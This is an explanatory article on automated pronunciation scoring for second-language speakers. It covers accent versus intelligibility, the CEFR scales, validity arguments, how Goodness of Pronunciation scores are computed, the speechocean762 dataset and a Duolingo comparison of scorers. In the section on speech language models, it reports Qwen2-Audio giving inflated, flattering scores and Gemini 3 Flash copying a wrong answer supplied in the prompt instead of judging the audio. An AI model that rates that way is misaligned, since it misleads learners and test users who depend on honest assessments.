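# Automated pronunciation scoring for second-language learners: validity, benefits and the risk of penalising accents

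## Accent, intelligibility and what a pronunciation score should measure

Automated pronunciation scoring uses software to judge how well a person pronounces a language. The software, or scorer, takes a recording of speech and returns a number for the whole recording or for each word or sound. Most of the people it scores are speaking a second language (an L2) and carry over habits from their first (their L1). Language apps use scorers to give feedback during practice, and test providers use them in exams that universities, employers and immigration offices rely on. The testing company ETS began using a scorer in 2006, on a practice version of its TOEFL exam (Cai, Naismith and colleagues, *Developing an Automatic Pronunciation Scorer*, 2025). Scorers appeal partly because human raters, who score speech against written criteria, need a lot of time, get tired and have biases of their own.

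There is less agreement about what the score should measure. Suppose a French speaker reads aloud the sentence "Please collect the papers by Thursday." The word "the" sounds close to "ze", "Thursday" begins with an "s" sound, and every syllable gets about the same weight. The accent is clearly foreign, but every listener who writes the sentence down gets all six words right. Should the learner get full marks because listeners understood every word, or a middling score because several sounds differ from those in a dictionary recording?

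### Accent, effort and understanding

Some of what listeners notice in the French speaker involves phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words in a language, such as the first sounds of "thin" and "tin". The rest is prosody, which covers stress, rhythm and intonation. Researchers who study how listeners perceive such speech use three separate measures.

Accentedness is how different a speaker sounds from a reference variety, as listeners judge it. Comprehensibility is how easy listeners say the speaker is to understand. Intelligibility is how much of the speech they actually understand. Huang (2021) measured all three. Listeners wrote down one sentence they heard from each of six speakers, and the percentage of correct words was the speaker's intelligibility score. They then heard three minutes of a lecture by the same speaker, rated on a nine-point scale how hard it was to understand,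 and rated the accent separately.

The measures can come apart in more than one direction. Here are invented results for three learners who read the sentence about the papers:

| Learner | Words written down correctly | Difficulty (1 = easy, 9 = very hard) | Accent (1 = none, 9 = very strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The French speaker | 6 of 6 | 2 | 8 |
| A speaker with a light accent who says "correct" for "collect" | 5 of 6 | 1 | 2 |
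| A speaker who puts stress and pauses in odd places | 6 of 6 | 6 | 5 |

Ratings of how easy speech is to understand cannot detect a misunderstanding that the listener never notices. For example, a learner with a light accent might say "collect the papers" and be heard as saying "correct the papers". The listener finds the sentence easy to follow, but marks the papers instead of gathering them up.

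In *Foreign accent, comprehensibility and intelligibility, redux*, Munro and Derwing reanalysed their 1995 study with newer statistics and kept its main conclusion that accent, comprehensibility and intelligibility are related but partly independent, and that speech can be heavily accented and still highly intelligible. They had also timed listeners, as they noted in *Foreign Accent, Comprehensibility, and Intelligibility in the Speech of Second Language Learners* (1999). L2 speech generally took longer to process than native speech, but they found no link between the strength of the accent and the extra time. However, Kang, Bae and Miao (2025), in *L2 speech intelligibility*, cite research in which intelligibility usually falls as accent grows stronger. A strong accent is therefore some evidence that listeners will struggle, but it is poor evidence about any one speaker, and pronunciation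 scores are given to individuals.

Intelligibility is also harder to measure than its definition suggests. Of the 50 studies that Kang and colleagues reviewed, 33 used transcription, 5 asked listeners to rate their own understanding and 14 used other methods; a few used more than one. Transcription tests whether listeners recognise the words, but they can get every word right and still miss the meaning. An alternative is to play short statements that are plainly true or false, such as a claim that April is the first month of the year, and ask listeners whether each is true. Munro, Derwing and Holtby used this method in *Evaluating Individual Variability* and noted that it tends to give results very similar to transcription. This eases the concern about transcription, at least for simple sentences.

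Intelligibility can also depend on who is listening. Kang and colleagues describe some studies in which listeners understood an accent better when they shared the speaker's L1, and others that found little or no such advantage. So "intelligible" means "intelligible to particular listeners", and anyone who builds a scorer to measure intelligibility has to choose those listeners.

### Two goals for learners

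In 2005 the applied linguist John Levis named two conflicting goals for learners' pronunciation. Under the Nativeness Principle, learners should master a prestige accent such as General American or Standard Southern British, and anything short of it counts as failure. Under the Intelligibility Principle, they should aim to understand and be understood.

Levis (2024), in *Challenging Native-Speakerism*, argues firmly for intelligibility over a nativelike accent as the goal. Adults very rarely acquire a nativelike accent, so nearly all of them would fail by the standard of the Nativeness Principle. Most conversations in English around the world take place between L2 speakers, and a native accent does not guarantee that other people will understand. Pronunciation still matters. Levis cites work by Jennifer Jenkins in which it caused about 67% of the breakdowns in understanding between L2 speakers.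 Mixing up "l" and "r" can turn one English word into another, while an unusual "th" rarely does much harm, so "l" and "r" should take priority when teaching time is limited.

The case for nativeness is stronger than its reputation among researchers suggests. It supplies a definite target, since a phonetician can write down a reference accent sound by sound, whereas Levis conceded in a 2024 interview with Zárate-Sández and Gonçalves that "we don't have a really good way to talk about intelligibility". Kang and Hirschi also report, in *Pronunciation Assessment Criteria and Intelligibility*, that most learners regard perfect native pronunciation as desirable. They attribute some of this to misunderstanding, and would teach learners that intelligible speech is a more achievable aim.

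But learners may have good reasons for wanting to reduce their accents. In *Phonological Scale Revision Process Report*, a review for the Council of Europe, Piccardo (2016) describes well-documented intolerance of non-standard speakers, however intelligible they are, and notes that many adult immigrants therefore seek out courses to neutralise their accents. Piccardo is critical of the view that correcting an accent threatens a learner's identity, because leaving learners uncorrected may put them at a social and professional disadvantage.

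This seems to be a good argument for offering accent coaching to people who ask for it, but it is a bad one for grading everyone by accent. A test that marks down intelligible speakers because employers will do so adds to the penalties they already face. An actor preparing a role, an opera singer working on diction or a call-centre worker whose employer wants a certain sound has good reason to want a score for closeness to a particular accent. That score does no harm as long as the learner chose the target accent and the score is labelled "closeness to this accent" rather than "pronunciation".

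### What the CEFR now asks of a speaker

The CEFR is the Council of Europe's six-level scale of language ability, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced), and authorities in Europe and beyond draw on it when they write language standards. The wording of its 2001 edition favoured native-like accents, perhaps unintentionally. A B1 speaker was clearly intelligible "even if a foreign accent is sometimes evident", while a B2 speaker had "a clear, natural, pronunciation and intonation". Piccardo and North (2017), in *Developing Phonology Descriptors for the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR)*, observe that "natural" suggests a native speaker as the standard, and that no other CEFR descriptor made such a comparison. Under that wording, the French speaker would not have progressed beyond B1.

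The Council of Europe has since rewritten the scale from scratch, and accent alone no longer keeps anyone out of any level. In *The CEFR Illustrative Descriptor Scales*, the levels differ mainly in how much effort the listener has to make. At A2, conversation partners need to ask for repetition from time to time. At B2, accent shows the influence of the speaker's other languages but has "little or no effect on intelligibility". At C2, speakers may keep features of another accent as long as these do not affect meaning at all. The scale uses "intelligibility" for what researchers would mostly call comprehensibility. Piccardo's team merged the two deliberately, to avoid confusing teachers.

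The French speaker would not necessarily get a C2. The separate scales for sounds and prosody are stricter than the overall scale. Speakers at C1 and C2 can articulate "virtually all the sounds of the target language". A speaker who is intelligible throughout "despite a few systematic mispronunciations" fits B2, and replacing every "th" is a systematic mispronunciation. For prosody, a speaker whose message is intelligible despite a strong L1 influence on stress and rhythm fits B1. Read literally, the new scales can therefore put a learner whom everybody understands at B2 for sounds and B1 for prosody. The Council of Europe took the native speaker out of the wording, but it still uses the sounds and stress patterns of the target language as the standard for learners near the top.

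Piccardo and North report that some 250 people checked the scales' draft descriptors for clarity and usefulness. In a further round, 272 people assigned 34 descriptors to levels and used most of them to assess three speakers on video. For 28 of the descriptors, at least 40% of respondents chose the intended level, so people who read the descriptors roughly agree on what they mean. The exercise did not measure whether listeners understand a C1 speaker better than a B2 speaker.

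### From a recording to a decision

Whichever goal a test provider picks, somebody has to show that the scores meet it. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. It depends on the construct, which is the ability the test is meant to measure. A low score for the French speaker is correct if the construct is closeness to an American accent, but a mistake if it is intelligibility.

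Testing researchers lay out the case for a score as a chain of claims. The first, scoring, is that the number captures what was good or bad about the speech in this recording. According to the framework in *Validation of educational assessments*, support for this claim comes from carefully tested scoring options and from the selection and training of raters. Software would also need evidence that it agrees with those raters and that nothing irrelevant affects the score. Cai and colleagues, who work on the Duolingo English Test, found some bias related to audio quality in their own scorer, and poor audio can come from the microphone rather than the speaker's pronunciation. They also complain that test providers often leave it unclear how their scorers reach a result. Without that information, outsiders can hardly examine the scoring claim.

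A well-founded score for one recording might still reflect the particular task. Generalisation is the claim that the speaker would have done about as well on other tasks of the same sort. A scorer that compares sounds with a reference would probably give the French speaker a higher score on a sentence with no "th" in it. Supporting the claim requires a sensible sample of tasks and scores reliable enough to rank the same people in much the same order when the sentences change.

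Extrapolation is the claim that the score reflects communication outside the test. For university admission, this means showing an association between test scores and performance in academic settings, the subject of *Investigating the Real-World Relevance of an Academic English Speaking Test* (2026). For pronunciation, the obvious study would test whether the people learners will speak to, many of them L2 speakers themselves, understand high scorers better than low scorers. Reading aloud is an odd basis for predicting this, since a speaker in conversation can notice that a listener is confused and try another word.

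In an interview with Schaefer and Martin, the language-testing researcher Daniel Isbell explains that a test may measure an ability well and still be the wrong basis for a particular decision about a learner. To defend its cut score, the lowest score it accepts, a university needs evidence that even a perfect measure of pronunciation would not provide: how students who score just above it go on to perform, whether those just below would have coped, and who is harmed if the cut score is set in the wrong place.

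How much of the chain matters depends on how the score is used. Zhang, Bridgeman and Davis, in *Validity considerations using automated scoring speaking assessment*, note that most commercial scorers are primarily for learning with low stakes or none, where near-instant, detailed feedback is an advantage over waiting for a person. Cai and colleagues argue that practice tools and high-stakes tests have different constructs. They say an app gives detailed feedback on sounds, stress and intonation, while a test has to judge pronunciation as part of overall proficiency.

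Scoring errors also have different consequences in apps and visa tests. A false alarm is acceptable speech that the scorer marks wrong. In an app it wastes a few minutes, and the learner can try again or ignore it. In a visa test the candidate may lose a job, a fee and several months. A missed error is a real problem that the scorer passes over. It leaves an app user with a habit that colleagues will struggle with, and in a test it may let through someone whom patients or passengers cannot follow. Apps still need to be accurate, however. Random mistakes average out over hundreds of exercises, but an app that flags the same harmless "th" every day will have the learner practising the wrong thing every day.

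### Two measures of agreement

Studies of automated scorers mostly report how well the software agrees with human raters, often as a correlation. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship. The usual version divides the covariance of the two sets by the product of their standard deviations, so it stays the same even if the software scores every learner higher or lower than the raters by a constant amount.

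Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement between two sets of scores on the same fixed scale. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same scores were paired at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

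Suppose raters give five speakers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and an automated scorer gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, but kappa is 0.8 because the scorer is always one point too harsh. If the cut score is 4, the middle speaker passes with the raters but fails with the scorer.

Both statistics are evidence about the scoring link of the chain only to the extent that the raters were rating the right thing. Piccardo cites research in which raters tended not to separate the different aspects of spoken ability, even after several long training sessions. If raters mark the French speaker down for sounding French, an automated scorer that does the same will closely match their scores.

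## How software turns speech into a pronunciation score

Reading aloud is the easiest speaking task to score automatically, because the software has the text before the learner starts to speak. The standard set-up, as Yan, Tsai and Chen describe it in *MuFFIN* (2025), takes the recording and the text the learner was supposed to read. For example, an app might show the sentence "I think so" and record the learner saying "I tink so".

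### From a sentence to a number

The software first looks up each word in a pronouncing dictionary and lists the phonemes it expects. For "think", these are "th", "i", "ng" and "k". Many speech programs use the Carnegie Mellon University dictionary, whose 39 phonemes are tailored to American English, as Chen, Ma and Hirschberg note in *Read to Hear* (2025).

The recording then goes through an acoustic model, a neural network that has learned from transcribed speech which sounds go with which phonemes. The model cuts the audio into short frames, often about 20 milliseconds long, and gives every phoneme a probability in each frame. In the opening frames of "tink", it might give "th" a probability of 0.05 and "t" 0.80, with the remaining 0.15 spread over the other phonemes.

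Next the software works out which frames belong to which phoneme. In forced alignment, it takes the expected phonemes in order and finds the boundaries that best fit the audio. It assigns every expected phoneme a stretch of audio, even if the learner didn't say it, so if a learner says "tink" for "think", the software assigns the "t" sound to "th".

Each slot then gets a score. The usual one is Goodness of Pronunciation (GOP), which Witt and Young proposed in 2000 and which now exists in many variants. Wong and Chen (2026), in *Goodness-of-pronunciation without phoneme time alignment*, give a common one for neural networks:

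GOP = mean of ln P(expected phoneme) − mean of ln P(best-scoring phoneme)

Both means cover the frames in the slot, and the best-scoring phoneme is the one with the highest mean. GOP is 0, its highest possible value, if that is the expected phoneme, and negative otherwise.

Suppose every frame in the slot has the probabilities above. GOP for "th" is then ln 0.05 − ln 0.80 = ln(0.05/0.80) = −2.77. An app with a threshold of −1.5 marks this as an error, because that threshold requires the expected phoneme to be at least 22% as probable as the best-scoring one, and "th" is only 6% as probable as "t". The app can also tell the learner that they seem to have said "t" instead.

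The score does not take into account whether listeners understood the learner. Every listener may have understood "I tink so" at once. If another learner says "correct" for "collect", and the model gives "l" a probability of 0.05 and "r" 0.80, the score is again −2.77, even though the listener will correct the papers instead of collecting them. Phoneticians have ranked pairs of English sounds by how much they matter for telling words apart, and a developer could use these rankings to weight errors. According to Cai and colleagues, existing scorers have not built them in.

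To score words and sentences, the simplest method is to average. With some invented values for the other sounds, "I tink so" comes out like this:

| Word | GOP of each phoneme | Word average |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 0 |
| think | "th" −2.77, "i" 0, "ng" −0.11, "k" 0 | −0.72 |
| so | "s" 0, "o" −0.06 | −0.03 |

The average over all seven phonemes is −0.42. An error that the app flagged in red at phoneme level barely affects the sentence score, and would affect it even less in a longer sentence.

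Averaging also treats errors of the same size alike. *speechocean762* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two learners saying "above". One gets the second vowel slightly wrong, and the other says "k" instead of "b". Each has mispronounced one phoneme, but most people would find the "k" much worse.

### Problems with alignment and GOP

Forced alignment is least reliable for the speakers who most need a pronunciation score. Its models are trained mostly on correctly pronounced speech, as Cao, Fan and colleagues explain in *Segmentation-Free Goodness of Pronunciation* (2025), so mispronunciations can cause it to misplace the boundaries between sounds. A speaker's accent, dialect, age or health can do the same. Neighbouring sounds also blend into each other, so there is often no exact boundary, and even trained phoneticians disagree about where one sound ends. If the software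 misplaces a boundary, it counts part of one sound towards its neighbour and may give a low GOP score to a sound that the learner said well.

Standard GOP can also represent only one kind of mistake, the substitution of one sound for another. If a Spanish speaker says "eschool" for "school", the extra vowel gets no score of its own because the dictionary pronunciation has no vowel before the "s". The aligner has to fit the vowel into the "s" or the silence before it. If a speaker drops a sound, the aligner still assigns it a stretch of audio that belongs to the neighbouring sounds. *Automated detection of pronunciation errors in non-native English speech employing deep learning* (2022) lists both weaknesses. It also gives an example of a correctly pronounced vowel that scores below the threshold, which was the same for all phonemes in that study.

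Cao and colleagues avoid the boundary problem by adding up all the possible ways of dividing the audio instead of choosing one. Their method compares how well the recording fits the expected phonemes with how well it fits sequences that may have a different, missing or extra sound at the point in question, so added and dropped sounds affect the score. The method still takes the correct pronunciation from the dictionary.

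The probabilities can also mislead. A neural network first produces a raw number for each phoneme, then converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. This conversion can make the network look far more certain than it should be. In *Evaluating Logit-Based GOP Scores for Mispronunciation Detection*, Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025) computed GOP from the raw numbers instead. The version that tracked human ratings best still flagged some vowels much more often than raters did, including the weak vowel at the start of "about" and the "oy" in "boy". It also missed errors that raters heard in the vowel of "cat" and the "sh" of "ship".

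### Where the reference accent comes in

A GOP scorer has no setting marked "accent". The accent gets in through the dictionary, the training speech and the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues ran into the dictionary problem with the word "fast". Most Chinese students learn at school to say it with the vowel of "father", as in southern England, but some use the American vowel of "cat". If the software accepts only one of these vowels, it marks down learners who use the other. The team therefore had five experts vote on which listed pronunciation was closest to each speaker's. This works as long as the speaker's pronunciation is on the list. Wong and Chen warn that dictionary variants may not capture the peculiarities of non-native speech. A standard dictionary will not list "tink" for "think", even though many people in Ireland say something close to it.

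The probabilities depend on whose speech the acoustic model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues released a scoring program alongside their recordings, and its model was trained on native speech. A probability of 0.05 for "th" therefore means roughly that native speakers seldom made this sound where the text had a "th". If the same network were trained on thousands of people who say "tink", with the word transcribed as "think", the probability of "th" would rise, perhaps enough to clear the threshold. The scorer would then be fairer to speakers who are easy to understand, but less useful to a learner who wants help with "th".

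Some researchers deliberately use native speech as the standard. Raissi, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *A Native-Reference Phone-Class Geometry for Second-Language Pronunciation Analysis*, average native speakers' versions of each phoneme in its context and measure how far a learner's versions lie from those averages. The method doesn't need a set text or recordings with labelled errors. It measures closeness to native speech, which suits a learner who has asked for that.

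Cao and colleagues explain that developers usually set the threshold using a small set of recordings in which people have marked the errors. If those people marked "tink" as wrong, the threshold will tend to be one that rejects "tink". Lowering it to −3 for every phoneme would accept "tink", but it would also accept "correct" said for "collect". Separate thresholds for each phoneme are common and would allow the software to be lenient on "th" and strict on "l" and "r".

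Developers can also loosen the reference by accepting some variant pronunciations. *LLMersion* (2026) describes a home-learning tool that compares the learner's phonemes with those of a synthetic American voice. The tool treats some variants as the same sound, such as the different American ways of saying the "t" in "water", so that they do not count as errors. The paper does not list "t" for "th" among these variants, so "tink" would presumably still count as an error.

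### Recogniser confidence

A much simpler score uses a speech recogniser, which is software that turns speech into text. Recognisers such as Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, attach a probability to each piece of text they produce, and a developer can average these probabilities to get a pronunciation score. Duolingo's English test already used recogniser confidence as part of its speaking score before Cai and colleagues built their new scorer, and they regard that confidence as a stand-in for intelligibility. A learner whose "I tink so" is transcribed as "I think so" with high confidence scores well, which is an improvement on GOP if the aim is to be understood.

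The recogniser's confidence depends on much more than pronunciation. "I think so" is such a common phrase that the recogniser may identify it confidently even if a learner says "tink". If the same learner says the surname "Thackeray" with the same "t", confidence may drop sharply. A cheap microphone or a noisy room may also lower it. A single average confidence score does not show the learner which sound to work on.

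The recogniser's confidence also depends on the speech it was trained on. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio, and its accuracy varies with the speaker's L1, according to research cited in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025). Low confidence may therefore mean that the training audio contained few speakers with the learner's accent. People used to that accent might understand the learner perfectly well.

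Wong and Chen derived phoneme scores from Whisper, which outputs pieces of spelling and gives no exact timings. They take several of its most probable transcripts, convert each into phonemes with a dictionary, and calculate how much probability supports each phoneme at each position. If the candidates are "I think so" with probability 0.7 and "I sink so" with 0.3, "th" gets 0.7 and passes easily. This comes closer to measuring which word a listener would hear, but a mispronunciation that does not change any of the candidate transcripts does not affect the score. The method's main advantage is that it works for languages such as Tamil, for which developers have little transcribed speech to train an acoustic model on.

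### Scorers that learn from human ratings

The models behind GOP and recogniser confidence were not trained to judge pronunciation. Other scorers are trained on recordings that people have rated, and learn to predict those ratings. These scorers often still use GOP as an input. GOPT, a widely used research scorer, feeds GOP values for each phoneme into a neural network that predicts several ratings at once, for phonemes, words and the whole utterance.

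Cai and colleagues' scorer works upwards through the same levels. A phoneme recognition model turns each 20-millisecond frame of speech into a list of numbers that describe the sound, and the scorer averages the frames within each phoneme. Another program converts the reference text into expected phonemes. The model has learned from a varied set of speakers a list of numbers that represents how each phoneme usually sounds. The scorer pairs the learner's numbers for each phoneme with those for the expected one and adds a measure of how similar they are.

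The results pass through a transformer, a kind of network that can use the rest of a sequence to interpret each item. The scorer then averages the phonemes within each word, passes the words through another transformer and averages those. A final layer turns that average into a pronunciation score. This resembles the averaging in the GOP table above, except that the transformers can adjust the values before they are averaged. In principle they can learn that "k" for "b" in "above" is worse than a slightly wrong vowel, or that the stress is on the wrong syllable.

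What these models learn depends on the ratings they are trained on. Cai and colleagues used 2,624 speech samples, most about 30 seconds long, from 1,312 test takers. Raters gave each sample a single score from 1 to 6, using CEFR descriptions of overall pronunciation, individual sounds and prosody. The scorer therefore has no fixed penalty for saying "tink" instead of "think", and deducts roughly what the raters deducted for similar speakers. The raters probably deducted something, at least near the top of the scale, where the CEFR is strict about individual sounds.

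Cai and colleagues argue that their scorer accounts for stress, rhythm and intonation because the raters were told to consider them. That is plausible, but no one can tell from the score alone which features produced it. A network trained on ratings can also learn to respond to anything else that tends to accompany low ratings in its data, such as background noise. GOP is a crude measure, but when it marks down a "th", a developer can trace the low score to two probabilities.

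### What speechocean762 can teach a scorer

Most research scorers are trained or tested on a dataset called speechocean762. Part of its appeal is that it is free to download and use, even for commercial products. Its 250 speakers, half of them children, have Mandarin as their first language. Each read 20 English sentences into a mobile phone in a small, quiet room, producing 5,000 recordings and about six hours of speech. Five experts listened to each recording at least three times and rated the sentence, its words and its phonemes.

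The experts' criteria explicitly penalise accent. A phoneme gets 2 points if it is correct, 1 if the speaker has "a heavy accent" and 0 if it is wrong or missing. A word with mostly correct phonemes but a heavy accent gets 7 to 9 out of 10. Intelligibility comes up mainly at the lower end of the scale, where a sentence with many mispronunciations that is "still understandable" gets 5 or 6 out of 10 for accuracy. A scorer that reproduced these ratings perfectly would mark down intelligible speakers for their accents.

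Mispronunciations are rare in the data. Parikh and colleagues report 3,401 mispronounced phonemes, out of about 94,000 in the dataset, going by the counts in *Transformer-Based Multi-Aspect Multi-Granularity Non-Native English Speaker Pronunciation Assessment* (2022). Fewer than 4% are therefore errors, and a scorer that approved everything would be right 96% of the time. To make up for this, Zhang and colleagues added artificial errors when they trained their own scoring program. They relabelled well-pronounced phonemes as bad examples of other phonemes, so that a good "cat" vowel became a bad "father" vowel. This trains a scorer to tell one English phoneme from another, but not to judge a sound that falls between the two, as learners' sounds often do.

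A scorer trained only on these recordings also has no examples of a French speaker's rhythm or an Arabic speaker's vowels. The recordings don't include anyone searching for a word either, because everyone was reading, and the sentences last only 4.3 seconds on average. When Cai and colleagues trained their own model on speechocean762 instead of their test takers' speech, it agreed with their raters noticeably less well. But the speakers, the task and the rating criteria all changed at once, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

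Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEnded*, tested a different task with speakers of the same L1. They collected about 10,000 spoken answers from Mandarin speakers to a chatbot's questions, such as what they planned to change next year. Scorers trained on speechocean762 were worse at rating fluency in these answers than Google's general-purpose Gemini models, which had no special training. They were better than Gemini at rating accuracy and prosody, so their training does carry over to some extent. The new dataset also applies a native-speaker standard, since full marks for accuracy require pronunciation that "feels native-level", as well as faultless grammar.

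### Free speech and the transcript that corrects the learner

When learners speak freely, the software has no text to compare their speech with. The usual solution is to run a speech recogniser and treat its transcript as the script. Cai and colleagues do this with Whisper, and so do Yan, Wang and colleagues in *HiPPO* (2025). The Duolingo system cuts the transcript into pieces of 10 to 35 words, aligns each piece with the audio and scores it as if the learner had read it aloud. Longer pieces count for more in the final average.

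In the examples that Cai and colleagues print, Whisper leaves out hesitations and repetitions and corrects some of the wording. Suppose a learner says "I tink he go, um, he go by bus", and Whisper produces "I think he goes by bus". Correcting "tink" is useful because the script then contains the "th" that the learner was aiming for. But the script omits the "um" and the false start, which are evidence about fluency, and the aligner still has to match their sounds to some part of the script. The script also contains the "z" at the end of "goes", which the learner never tried to say, so a grammar mistake may lower the pronunciation score.

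A wrong transcript does more harm. If a learner means "collect the papers" but says "correct the papers", Whisper will probably write "correct". The scorer then checks for an "r", finds a good one and gives it full marks. The learner can therefore lose points for a harmless "tink" but not for a mistake that changes the meaning. Whisper may still produce "collect" from the context, for example if the learner goes on to say where to put the papers, but the scorer cannot check what the learner meant.

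Researchers have tried to make transcripts more literal. Whisper has no setting for keeping "um" and "uh". *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* reports that prompting it to keep them helps, but often makes it add words that nobody said. *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (2025) describes further training on about 55 hours of learners' speech, transcribed with its hesitations. More literal transcripts should help with scoring fluency, but they don't reveal that a learner who said "correct the papers" meant "collect", because even a perfect transcript says "correct".

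Some research on scoring free speech uses only recordings of people reading aloud. Yan and colleagues trained and tested HiPPO on speechocean762, simulating free speech by withholding the script and using Whisper's transcript instead. Training starts mostly with the real script and gradually moves to the transcript. This is a reasonable way to teach a scorer to cope with recognition errors, but people reading a short sentence rarely change their wording partway through, as speakers do when talking freely.

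### Asking a speech language model

A speech language model is a large language model that takes audio as input, so a developer can ask it to rate a recording. In January 2026, Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues tried this in *Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech*. They used Qwen2-Audio, in which an audio component derived from Whisper passes its output to a language model. Their prompt gave the target sentence, told the model that it was a pronunciation expert, asked for scores from 0 to 10 for accuracy, fluency, prosody and completeness, and described what each level meant.

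A developer who wants the model to rate intelligibility instead of accent only has to change the instructions, with no new dataset or retraining. However, the model may not follow them. Qwen2-Audio gave nearly everyone a score between 7 and 9. Human raters had given 863 of the 5,000 sentences 6 or less for accuracy, but the model gave none of them a score that low. Parikh and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that developers train these models to be helpful and polite, and that the training data probably contained little badly pronounced speech. An app built this way would hardly ever penalise an accent, but it would also tell learners they are doing well when nobody can understand them.

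Qwen2-Audio is small and old by the standards of late 2026. Current models may do better, but greater general ability does not guarantee this. Chen, Zhou and colleagues found no clear improvement on their free-speech recordings when they moved from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5.

Further training on rated speech helps a good deal. In *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment*, Wang, Wei and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) gave the same model the expected text and phonemes and trained it to write out a score for every sentence, word and phoneme. Before this training, its word scores were essentially unrelated to the raters' scores. Afterwards, its sentence and word scores were comparable to those of some established systems, but its phoneme scores remained weak. Fine-tuning also makes the model somewhat less flexible, because it now reproduces the judgements of a particular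 group of raters, as any other trained scorer does.

Fine-tuned models can also explain their scores in words, which would help learners if the explanations were true. In *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales*, Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give ratings and reasons together. To counter its tendency to rate too high, they built training pairs of right and wrong ratings in which most of the wrong ones were too low. The model's reasons usually fitted its own sentence scores, but they seldom identified the errors that raters had marked in particular words and phonemes. One reason was that "TROOPS has a slight error in the second letter". Because this refers to a letter rather than a sound, the model probably based it more on the text in the prompt than on the recording.

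Two studies of other kinds of speech rating give more cause for concern, although neither tested pronunciation. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, found that all six speech language models they tested as judges tended to prefer louder audio. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, asked models to name the emotion in a recording, with and without a wrong answer from another program. Gemini 3 Flash was right 47% of the time with the audio alone and 10% of the time when it was also given the wrong answer. It ignored the wrong answers completely when asked which language the speaker was using. Park and colleagues conclude that models copy the supplied answer when they cannot work it out from the audio. Copying seems likely in pronunciation scoring too, because speech language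 models are weak at judging individual phonemes and the prompt usually contains the expected text.

### Rating a description of the audio

An ordinary language model can also score pronunciation from a text description of the recording alone. In *Read to Hear*, Chen and colleagues present TextPA, which gives the model Whisper's transcript and two strings of phonemes from other recognition programs, one of which also provides the length of each pause. The model compares the phonemes with what it has learned about how the words should sound, then produces scores for accuracy and fluency, with reasons. A separate program measures how well the recognised phonemes match the dictionary pronunciation of the transcript, and the final accuracy score is the average of this measure and the language model's accuracy score.

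This method needs no rated recordings, and text is cheaper to process than audio. In April 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million units of audio and 15 cents per million units of text for one of its small models. The language model can also give specific reasons for a score, because it has the evidence in writing. But the feedback depends on an accurate transcript. When one speaker tried to say "Maybe we should get some cake", Whisper transcribed the last word as "cards". The language model detected that the sounds did not fit "cards" and described the vowel as slightly off, closer to "cot". The mispronunciation was real, but the advice was about a word the learner had not tried to say.

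Chen and colleagues also compared a large version of Whisper with a tiny one. When the language model had only the transcript, the tiny version led to better ratings. They compare the large version to a listener with excellent English, who can understand even poor pronunciation, and the tiny one to a listener with limited English, who needs clear speech. A transcript full of errors is therefore a useful sign of poor pronunciation. When the language model also had the phoneme strings, the large version gave better results on free speech, because the phonemes then had to be compared with an accurate text.

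Prosody is the main thing a written description leaves out. Chen and colleagues tried adding a standard notation for pitch and phrasing, but the language model could not make good use of it. Their method also still judges learners against a reference accent. In the simpler of their two prompts, the top score stands for native-speaker proficiency, and the matching program takes off points for "tink" because the dictionary lists "think". Most of the learners in their data were trying to sound American. Chen and colleagues warn that systems like theirs may mark understandable speech as wrong because they concentrate on a single accent.

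## Studies comparing automated scores with human ratings

Most of the evidence on automated pronunciation scorers comes from comparing their scores with human ratings. Researchers collect recordings of learners, and raters score them against written criteria. The software scores the same recordings without access to the ratings, and the researchers calculate how closely the two sets of scores agree. Two or more people rate some of the recordings, because the agreement between raters suggests how much agreement to expect from the software.

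Saito, Macmillan and colleagues (2022), in *Automated assessment of second language comprehensibility*, reviewed 11 studies comparing automated scores with human ratings. Correlations were mostly .7 to .9 between human raters and .6 to .8 between software and human raters. The studies are hard to compare because some raters judged individual sounds while others judged fluency or overall speaking ability, and some speakers read sentences aloud while others talked freely. A single study that runs several scorers on the same recordings is more useful.

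### Duolingo's comparison of scorers

Cai and colleagues compared automated scores with human ratings while developing their scorer for the Duolingo English Test. They used 2,624 speech samples from 1,312 people who took the test in 2022 and early 2023 and spoke freely about a picture or a question. The L2 speakers had 29 different L1s, and the team aimed for an even spread of proficiency. About a tenth of the samples came from native English speakers.

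Two Duolingo raters both scored every sample in a pilot set, and two contractors scored the rest, all on the CEFR-based scale from 1 to 6. About a fifth of the rest were scored by both contractors, whose ratings never differed by more than two levels and differed by two levels only five times.

To test the new scorer, the team divided the samples into five parts, trained it on four and had it score the fifth, then repeated this until it had scored every part. Each person had supplied two samples, so the test is fair only if both always went into the same part. Otherwise, the scorer was tested on some voices it had already been trained on.

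The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each score with its rank (lowest, second lowest and so on) before calculating the correlation, so only the order of the speakers matters. For comparison, the team also tried GOP, Whisper's confidence in its own transcript, and two scores from a pronunciation service that Microsoft sells to developers. These were the results:

| Source of the scores | Rank correlation with raters | Quadratic weighted kappa |
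|---|---|---|
| GOP, averaged over all phonemes | .66 | .60 |
| New scorer, trained on speechocean762 | .71 | .65 |
| Whisper's confidence | .72 | .69 |
| Microsoft's pronunciation score | .75 | .70 |
| Microsoft's prosody score | .77 | .71 |
| New scorer, trained on Duolingo's ratings | .82 | .81 |
| A second rater | .86 | .87 |

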